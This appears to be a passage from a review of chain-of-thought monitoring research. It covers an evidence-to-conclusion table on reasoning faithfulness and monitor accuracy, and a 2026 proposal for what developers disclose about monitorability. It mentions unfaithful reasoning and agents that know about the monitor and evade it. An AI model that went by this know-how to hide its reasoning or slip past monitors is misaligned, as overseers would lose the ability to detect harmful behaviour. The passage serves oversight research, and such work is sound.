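| Link | Status | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| From computation to reasoning | Unsupported: the reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of cases, but tests of the model's internals did not show that it reflected the computation | Not licensed: showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer |
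| From reasoning to answer | Assumed: nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed | Conditionally licensed: treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning |
| From reasoning and answer to verdict | Supported: the monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases | Licensed: using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases |

The format keeps readers from mistaking a good monitoring result for evidence of faithfulness. However, the label "supported" can leave out important details. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but with so few cases its true accuracy could be as low as 84.6%. A rule that used only the answer was also right every time. The full template includes an entry for the comparison used, and without it a reader could easily conclude that the reasoning had helped.

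### Five conditions, each with an indicator

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose what developers should publish about each major model. They divide chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions and choose an indicator for each from 21 candidates.

| Condition | Indicator | What the developer discloses |
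|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex problems | Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified third parties |
| People can read the reasoning | Naturalness | An average legibility rating from 0 to 4, by a model calibrated against human ratings |
| The reasoning reflects the computation | Faithfulness | Results of several tests, because no single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness |
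| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor, and how the tested system differs from the one in use |
| Reasoning adds something to actions | Uplift | Results with actions only, reasoning only and everything |

*Uplift* here means the gain over a monitor that sees only actions, whereas Anwar and colleagues measure the gain over the prompt alone.

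Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three as fully reporting uplift and partly reporting the other four indicators. Full reporting therefore seems feasible, but the companies use different tests and definitions, so their figures are hard to compare.

The faithfulness condition is debatable because Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring does not require faithfulness. If they are right, a low faithfulness score is a reason to look more closely at detection but doesn't show that monitoring has failed.

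Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on the results. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them. As a result, two developers could both report an uplift of 10 points even though one tested agents that knew about the monitor and the other tested agents that didn't. Davies and Bearman ask for results broken down by threat scenario, but readers would see this difference only if the description of each scenario included what the agent knew.
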